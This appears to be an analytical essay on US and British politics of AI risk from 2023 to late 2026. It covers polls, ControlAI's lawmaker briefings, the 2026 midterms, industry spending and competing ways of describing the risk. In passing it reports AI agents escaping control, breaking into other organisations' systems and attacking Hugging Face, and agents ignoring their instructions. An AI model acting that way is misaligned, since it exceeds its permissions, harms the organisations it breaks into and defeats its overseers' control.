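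This is suggestive, but Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, as could a few more weeks of news about AI.

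The focus group findings do fit the health research on remedies. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" but were more open to specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents or an emergency off switch for AI systems. In July, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If this is true more widely, campaigners for those measures don't first have to convince everyone that AI poses an extinction risk.

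### Public concern from 2023 to 2026

The public warnings of 2023 seem to have had little effect on how much Americans worry about extinction from AI. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% said very or somewhat. In a smaller YouGov (2023) poll on 20 November, after the one-sentence statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, the share was 43%. The pause letter came out before the first poll, so the two polls don't cleanly compare opinion before and after the warnings, but they show no lasting increase in concern.

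In Britain, the warnings coincided with a clear change on a different question. YouGov (2023) let people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the share who chose AI or robots rose by 10 points. This question measures which dangers come to mind, and people can choose AI without worrying much about it. The release of ChatGPT only months earlier may also have contributed to the increase.

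The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of these dangers, asks samples of about 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without giving them a list, and counts how many mention AI. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the incidents of summer 2026. The group calls its method rough and doesn't put much weight on the 34% by itself. But the last increase is larger than chance would usually produce with samples of this size, and larger than the one that followed the warnings of 2023.

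General unease about AI was growing well before the incidents. In June 2026, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people over 30, most of that rise came in the first two years. YouGov (2025) reported that worry about extinction also grew during 2025.

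In September 2026 the public heard about escaped AI agents, a researcher who quit Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and company leaders who wanted to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. That rise could easily be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives at the end of the month, little changed since March.

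The incidents and warnings of 2026 may have raised fear of extinction without changing people's overall view of AI much. It is hard to say whether the incidents or the warnings had more effect, because they came within weeks of each other and the warnings often cited the incidents.

Fear also appears to have increased since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have influenced conservatives, but two polls can't establish that.

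Estimates of how many people believe in AI catastrophe vary widely because pollsters ask different questions. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity but only 17% thought it almost certain. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably count as concerned in the Quinnipiac poll, because even a small chance of human extinction is serious.

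### From worry to votes and action

In late May and early June 2026, just before the incidents, the American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both. They make up about 7% of those who expected extinction, which is hardly more than the 6% of all voters who listed AI. Expecting extinction therefore seems to have made almost no difference to how highly people ranked the issue.

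By October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Pew's respondents could call every issue very important, so this doesn't mean that AI's salience had jumped from 6% to 44%. In the same survey, 84% called the economy very important, and AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy.

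AI may also influence votes through data centres. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who support building them nearby, and only 8% liked them for it. A nearby data centre is a concrete concern, and people can object to its noise without having any opinion on losing control of AI.

Support for government action is much broader than worry about extinction or interest in AI as a voting issue. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Politico found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% against, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people would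 rather slow AI down than stop it.

Even this support didn't depend on the summer's events. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters polled on 10 and 11 June preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for such rules and chose the alternatives, so its poll probably overstates support, but later polls by news organisations also found support for them.

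Telling a pollster that you support a rule takes only a few seconds, and none of these experiments or polls establishes that a warning about AI led people to call a legislator, give money or vote differently. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning several thousand people to receive a message about extinction, a message about jobs or no message. Half of the messages would include a request to contact the recipient's representative about a particular bill, and researchers would count the calls and emails over the next month. The experiment would also test whether adding a specific remedy to a warning helps with AI as it does with health.

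## How public concern and direct briefings reach lawmakers

Voters' concerns about AI can affect policy only if lawmakers notice them and think they matter. Lawmakers may see these concerns in what people post and read, hear about AI directly from campaigners and experts, or draw lessons from elections and donors. Researchers have studied the first two routes fairly carefully, but mostly before ChatGPT. The American elections of November 2026 provide much newer evidence, though many other issues affected the results.

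### Public attention

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether the American public leads Congress on AI. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages tagged #AI and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, from 2017 to 2019. He added 5,773 New York Times articles as a rough measure of the national mood.

Schiff used keyword lists to sort the messages into three frames. "Innovation" covered growth and business, "competition" covered China and the military, and "ethics" covered bias and privacy. The ethics keywords also included "threat", "humanity" and "human control", so warnings about catastrophic risk would mostly have counted as ethics.

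He then counted the messages week by week. One of his models predicts lawmakers' attention from the previous two weeks, and for Congress it amounts to

$$C_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(b_k C_{t-k} + c_k P_{t-k} + d_k N_{t-k}\right) + e_t$$

where $C_t$ is the change in the number of AI messages from Congress in week $t$, $P$ is the same for the public, $N$ is the same for New York Times articles, and $e_t$ is everything the model leaves out. The $c$ terms show whether the public's earlier posts help to predict lawmakers' later ones. Schiff ran matching equations for the public and the newspaper to see whether Congress led them instead.

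In this model, past public messages explained about 9–10% of the variation in lawmakers' attention, and past newspaper coverage explained 4–5%. Past messages from Congress explained almost none of the variation in the public's attention. Schiff also ran simpler regressions that compared the two groups within the same week. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, messages from Congress were 22% above their usual level, or about one and a half extra messages a week. The increase was 20% for messages about innovation, 13% for ethics (which could easily be chance), and 4% for competition.

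A striking new product could have prompted both the public and Congress to post, so this doesn't prove that the public influenced Congress. Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out such events and warns against reading the results as causal.

The timing is also weaker evidence than it first appears. When Schiff used only earlier weeks in the simpler regressions, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. His main result therefore depends largely on the public and Congress posting about AI in the same week, which is little evidence of who led whom. Congress "predicted" the public in the same week about as reliably as the reverse, but the increase was only 2% of the public's usual volume. Schiff takes the larger percentage increase for Congress as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress. But Congress posted only about seven messages a week, compared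 with the public's 31,000, and small counts vary much more in proportion, so the percentage for Congress would probably be larger whoever was leading.

Over the three years, the share of lawmakers' AI messages that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while among the public it rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Lawmakers evidently became interested in ethics without much prompting from Twitter, and may have heard about it from academics, campaigners or their own staff. However, people who use the hashtag #AI are probably keener on technology than most voters. Schiff also found, when he checked by hand, that his keywords had missed about 30% of the public's messages about ethics, which would make a real link between public and lawmakers' interest harder to find.

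An earlier study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, found that the general public didn't lead Congress, although people who followed politics closely had a modest influence. AI may have been an exception, or Schiff's same-week results may overstate the public's role. Either way, his data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release. During the period he studied, few voters cared about AI, and a message about it committed a lawmaker to very little.

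### Emails to state legislators

An experiment can rule out the common causes that could confound Schiff's first study. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails described the think tank and linked to its website. They also varied whether an email emphasised economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects.

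All the emails invited legislators to an online seminar. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

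Both percentages are relative to the control group, so they could describe a small change. If 5 in every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would make that 6.7. Legislators ignore most email. When the same researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey that December, only 129 offices took part, according to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. A survey takes more effort than a click, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

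Clicks are also weak evidence of influence on votes, since an aide may have clicked out of curiosity and the legislator may never have heard about it. The control emails probably gave recipients less to click on, which could explain some of the difference.

The experiment helps explain the Twitter results. When a think tank emailed legislators' offices, they were as interested in ethics as in competition, even if Congress hadn't followed the public's posts on ethics. Offices in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, which suggests that some were looking for basic information. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so emails may be least useful to legislators with the fewest other sources of advice. The experiment didn't test emails about human extinction.

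### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has tried a much franker message. The group wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff write to lawmakers they don't know, meet them to explain the risk of extinction, and ask for their public support. The British statement they ask lawmakers to sign opens by citing calls from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads to make extinction risk a global priority. Signatories then describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and ask Britain to deliver the binding regulation it promised.

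Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. About half of the British lawmakers it briefed later supported the campaign. By 5 May, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. These later figures come from an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum.

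The briefings clearly led to some activity in Parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted the data centre shutdown amendment with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The group also counts two House of Lords debates among its results, although Lord Fairfax could also cite a warning from the head of MI5 for the January 2026 debate. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and Andrea credits the group with a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The link between ControlAI and the amendment is much firmer than the link between the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit, because the group helped with the text. There is no similar link to a law, since the British government still hadn't introduced its promised bill.

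The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient. It shows that about three advisers, starting without contacts, could get more than 100 politicians to sign a statement that mentions extinction, which many people in politics would have doubted.

The ranking is less convincing, because at least two other campaigns recruited MPs faster. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, or about seven a month. Only about half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters were MPs, so it recruited about three MPs a month over 16 months. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign got 412 MPs to sign in three and a half years, nearly ten a month, and helped to win the Climate Change Act of 2008. However, Friends of the Earth had far more staff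 than ControlAI and asked MPs for a signature that was easier to give.

lgonza and the co-author fairly point out that these campaigns began with much better-known issues. They also rate ControlAI's request as a demanding one. I'd be less sure of that for Labour MPs, who were being asked to support a promise from their own manifesto.

The study is also not independent of ControlAI. Its authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The paper discloses these ties. More importantly, the study had no control group, so it can't show how many signatories would have supported regulation without a briefing.

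Politicians who accepted a meeting were probably more sympathetic than average. The evaluation's 48.5% success rate excludes anyone who already supported the campaign, but it can't exclude people who were merely inclined to agree. Andrea says the group began by writing to all British lawmakers. Westminster alone has 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers, and ControlAI held just over 160 meetings, so the great majority never had one. Some were surely just busy, but an MP who agrees to discuss superintelligence with a stranger is probably more curious or more worried than one who doesn't. Andrea also says many lawmakers had never heard of the risk before their meeting, but someone new to the subject can still be easy to persuade, for example because she already distrusts technology companies.

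ControlAI could test with fairly little effort whether its briefings influence lawmakers. Of the next 60 lawmakers who agree to a meeting, it could brief a random half immediately and the rest three months later, then compare what the two groups say and sign before the second group is briefed. To learn about lawmakers in general, it would have to invite lawmakers at random and count everyone it invited, including those who never replied.

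Growth in the number of signatories may also have slowed. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the number at "more than 125" on 30 July, nearly three months after the evaluation's count and two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. That figure may have been out of date, but if it was accurate, ControlAI may have already reached most of the lawmakers who were easy to persuade.

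Meetings seem to work better than form emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these produced five to ten signatories. Each signature therefore took at least 1,000 emails, compared with about two meetings. But the emails took ControlAI's staff much less time, and may have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

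The companies have concentrated on people with more power. According to the evaluation, ministers met the industry or its supporters about AI at least 530 times from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and met ControlAI about once. Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers and peers, who can ask questions and propose amendments but don't decide which bills the government introduces. This probably explains much of why so many signatures have produced no law.

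### *The Day After*

Even when a frank message reaches a leader, its effect on policy can be hard to establish. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. President Ronald Reagan had seen it at Camp David the month before and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later, he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to eliminate their countries' medium-range, land-based nuclear missiles.

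Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but much weaker evidence that it changed his policy. In the same entry he resolved to maintain a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, and he had believed in both before he saw the film. In March 1983 he had already proposed a missile defence programme that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Reports that a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed Soviet leaders may also have influenced him. Some of the film's admirers credit it with helping to bring about the treaty, but Reagan had no Soviet partner for one until Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

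The film may well have strengthened a conviction Reagan already held. Its effect on the public is disputed too, since some surveys from the time found viewers' opinions on arms policy hardly changed.

### What part AI played in the November 2026 elections

Lawmakers can ignore a film or a briefing more easily than an election. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Many of the winners had campaigned against data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all taken a hard line on data centres.

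Exit polls confirm that voters disliked AI and data centres, but they do not show that this decided the election. NBC found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, though other issues mattered more to them. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. About four in ten wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, according to *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026). CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump and stressed the cost of living.

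Democrats would therefore probably have won without AI. Wiblin, who wants much stronger AI rules, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. That seems plausible, but these polls aren't precise enough to confirm it.

The best evidence that data centres gained Democrats some votes comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House, and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. But Trump had loudly promoted data centres, so people who turned against him for other reasons may then have turned against data centres too.

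Few people in the survey seemed to be thinking of catastrophe. When the researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, which might include some worry about losing control of AI.

Ballot measures are easier to interpret because people vote on the policy itself. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures that limited data centre construction, according to Talking Points Memo. These votes imposed restrictions without action by Congress, but they regulate only buildings and their use of power and water, so a developer can train the same dangerous model somewhere else.

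### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of political groups fought over AI regulation, and both got much of their money from people in the AI industry. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Public First wants stricter rules, and its funders include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won.

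These success rates are weak evidence of the money's effect, because a group can improve its record by backing people who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites reporting by WIRED. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together and finds that they lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. But her tally mostly reflects the cryptocurrency industry, whose main group alone spent $166 million.

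Money may matter more in primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, UA.News' summary of reporting by TechCrunch. It used $8 million of this to oppose Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a House primary in Manhattan in June. Public First, another AI group, spent $15 million supporting him. Because that was nearly twice as much, his defeat is poor evidence that the industry can buy a result.

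The industry's spending also failed in South Carolina. Two committees tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, but she lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Campaign money could still influence policy by frightening lawmakers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" them into keeping quiet about AI safety. If that worked, lawmakers would have held back bills, which election results can't show. But the attack on Bores also hurt the network. It mobilised supporters of regulation, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to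 President Biden, expects members of Congress to be much more afraid of voters than of the industry's spending.

Donors can't count on the loyalty of the candidates they support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First may be able to rely more on two of the winners it backed, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Both have already written AI laws in their states and will bring that experience to the House.

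Warnings about extinction also appeared in the campaign, though perhaps not as the people who gave them intended. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology billionaires who were building bunkers while they warned that their own creations could end humanity, and he used the warning as a reason to distrust their companies.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Between 2019 and 2022, Democrats and Republicans in state legislatures often cooperated on AI. To study this period, Jacobson and colleagues surveyed legislators and examined four debates over state laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedies they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

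AI was not a partisan issue at first. A legislator worried about biased software could, for example, treat it as an insurance pricing issue and avoid an argument about race and policing. Academics whom both parties trusted often advised legislators, and many early proposals were mild. Jacobson and colleagues found that agreement became harder as lobbyists organised, bills grew stricter and AI became tied to subjects the parties already disagreed on.

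Much of this had happened in national politics by November 2026. Trump promoted data centres and opposed binding rules. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Many Democrats campaigned against technology billionaires, and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". A Republican who favours safety testing may find it harder to vote for a bill that Democrats present as protection from billionaires.

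Voters are less divided than politicians. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community. Wiblin cites polling in which almost 80% of Republicans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Fear of extinction is more partisan, having grown among liberals but not conservatives. Campaign money also goes to both parties. Leading the Future backed some Democrats, and Public First backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

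The parties seem to be dividing faster over the AI industry than over particular safety measures. This matters because Democrats can't pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even united Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans. Opponents of regulation can therefore block a bill even after losing an election badly.

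Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto might require weakening the bill until it did little good. He expects more agreement on narrower measures, such as protecting models from Chinese theft, and perhaps on protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. Democrats will control the committees, so they can question executives under oath without any Republican votes. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has already joked about how many subpoenas technology companies will receive.

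## Disputes over how AI risk should be described

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists data centres, frontier model safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security as likely subjects for bills in the Congress that meets in January 2027. If lawmakers settle on one description of the AI problem, some remedies will seem obvious to them and others irrelevant.

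### Five descriptions of the problem

People who describe AI as a threat to human existence often want governments to ban companies from building the most dangerous systems. ControlAI takes this position in Britain. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

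Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables, so they think a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only after someone had automated everything from mining to chip-making, which would take a long time and give governments many chances to step in. They also compare the case for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however improbable.

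That comparison only works against people who rely on a tiny probability. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the risk at 5%. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 400 million lives, a finite but enormous number. A critic therefore has to show that 5% is much too high. The argument from dependence is a serious attempt to do so, but it has little bearing on smaller losses of control, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out without needing to run a power station.

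Groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, start with documented harms, including facial recognition errors and biased decisions about jobs. They favour audits for discrimination and limits on surveillance. Trade unions are more likely to start with job losses, which removing bias may not prevent, since an unbiased hiring program can still replace recruiters. The focus on documented harms has the best evidence behind it, because regulators can count cases such as wrongful arrests. Critics reply that the worst harms may have no precedent, and that rules on how people use software miss dangers that arise during training.

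Officials who treat AI as a national security issue concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and they usually want people with security clearances to examine models. On 10 November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill to make such reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful new models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine each one and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to act on the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, unless the government missed its deadline. Trump also cited national security in his June order but explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, so people who describe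 AI risk in this way can still disagree about whether to make anything binding.

According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, objects that the security approach favours secrecy and executive discretion and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy makes sense when a test result would help someone build a weapon, but it is much harder to justify when the result shows that an agent ignores its instructions.

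People who worry most about China fear that America will move too slowly. Trump tasked the Super Intelligence Force with making sure the country "continues to lead the World", and he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This view usually leads to support for data centres and opposition to new rules at home, but it can also lead to restrictions on others. Congress may tighten controls on chip exports, and another of Gottheimer's bills would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. Critics usually object that each country can use the other's speed as a reason to skip precautions. Fear of China also doesn't help an official decide which precautions are worth the delay.

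The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and customers have to reorganise their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to build resilience, for example through better cyber defences. They oppose limits on who may build or share powerful models because they think such limits would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

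The incidents of 2026 pose a problem for this view, because OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems before any slow-moving customer had adopted them. But ordinary cyber defences of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have helped the victims. Kapoor, who has since worked on how to test agents, told the Associated Press that a test which only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way, and people who fear extinction from AI would agree.

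Nearly everyone in these disputes could support incident reporting. It would help Narayanan and Kapoor see how quickly harms are spreading, and help Sanders see how often agents escape. But a ban on superintelligence only makes sense to people who think superintelligence is possible and would be dangerous.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction didn't make people noticeably less worried about present harms. But Richards and colleagues argue that institutions may have to choose which risks to address, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funders have limited money. They add that rules written with superintelligence in mind may hinder other aims. For example, limits on the open release of models might make an AI less likely to escape human control, but they could also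 make models less transparent and protect monopolies.

The grants that are easiest to trace show no loss of funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, less than three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, raising its annual support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work. But these foundations already cared about present harms, and they may have been discussing some of the grants before the statement. Grants from a funder with one AI budget and no settled view of the risks would be better evidence.

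The record on laws is mixed. Biden's order dealt mostly with ordinary harms, and between June and November 2023 members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so time on the Senate floor is better evidence. On 9 November 2026, about two months after some of the most alarming warnings so far, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with data centres' effect on electricity costs, according to Crowell & Moring.

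Two other cases fit the distraction argument better. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had a fair reason, since other bodies were already working on bias and disinformation. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, but kept to its timetable for the most powerful models. The delay seems to have had more to do with unfinished technical standards and complaints from business than with fear of extinction.

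There is less evidence on media coverage. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose after the warnings of spring 2023, while interest in existential risk soon fell back. But searches are only a rough guide to what newspapers print, and ChatGPT probably raised interest in all AI topics. Present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings. The 2023 warnings seem unlikely to have taken much money or attention away from present harms, but a modest loss is quite possible.

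A proper test would need an institution that has a fixed amount of time or money to share out. Suppose researchers counted the hours a committee spent on extinction ($E$) and on present harms ($H$) before and after a warning, and calculated

$$d = \frac{\Delta H}{\Delta E}$$

where $\Delta$ means the change in each. If the committee added ten hours on extinction and cut four from present harms, $d$ would be −0.4. A value near −1 would strongly support the distraction argument. If $d$ were near zero, the extra time would have come from unrelated subjects or from longer sittings. The researchers would also need similar committees that had ignored the warning, because an incident could change both numbers at once. And they would have to look at hours as well as shares, since the share for present harms can fall while the hours rise.

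Congress may soon provide a rough test of whether attention to loss of control crowds out attention to civil rights. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues. While AI is split among committees, time that one committee spends on loss of control doesn't have to reduce the time another spends on civil rights. A single panel would have to divide its time between the two, and researchers could check whether crowding out got worse after that.

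### Whether developers profit from alarm

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Other critics say that a company calling its product dangerous is also calling it powerful.

The charge that warnings about AI serve as advertising has some basis. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and offered it to a group of American companies, because it said the model was extremely good at finding critical software flaws. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) suggests that this announcement was decisive in turning the Trump administration towards testing models before release. The announcement was also excellent publicity for a company selling a security product.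 But outsiders could check Anthropic's claim, and the British institute did so within a week. Nobody can check a claim about a model that doesn't exist yet, so the charge is stronger against vague warnings of future catastrophe.

Regulation can also shut out rivals, because many of its costs don't depend on a company's size. A $5 million safety review would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year and 25% from one that earns $20 million. California mostly avoided this by reserving its heavier duties for developers with large revenues. Ng's charge is stronger for open-weight models. OpenAI could manage a rule that a developer must always be able to shut its model down, but a company of any size that lets anyone download its model would find it almost impossible to comply.

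OpenAI's lobbying doesn't look much like a campaign for such rules. Sam Altman did propose a licensing agency to senators in May 2023. But TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". So OpenAI has warned about AI in general while resisting several specific rules. The Associated Press reports that it has more recently called for extra money for the American testing centre, but this places little burden on the company because the centre can't block a release. Anthropic fits Ng's charge better in one respect, since it has supported binding rules and spent money backing candidates who favour them, though those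 rules also bind Anthropic.

Executives who play down the risk also have commercial interests. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, called it "absurd" to spend all our time debating extinction. That November Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" could crowd out nearer problems. Meta was giving its models away for anyone to download, so it had a lot to lose from strict rules. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote an argument against making extinction a global priority, is a vice-president at Google. Commercial interests don't show that these executives are wrong, or that the executives who signed the extinction statement are. Geoffrey Hinton gave up his job at Google before signing the statement, which is hard to explain as marketing.

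### What changed along with the names

The philosopher Gina Helfrich argued in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that people should stop saying "frontier AI". In her view, the word "frontier" recalls the colonial settlement of inhabited land. She also thinks it draws attention to hypothetical future systems and away from the people whom existing systems harm.

The choice of term seems to have had little effect on which models the law covers. California regulates "frontier developers", Biden's order covered "dual-use foundation models", and the EU refers to "systemic risk", but all three used computing power to identify much the same kind of system. Helfrich may still be right about the term's effect on attention, because a body set up to study the frontier has little reason to examine the older software that a welfare office uses.

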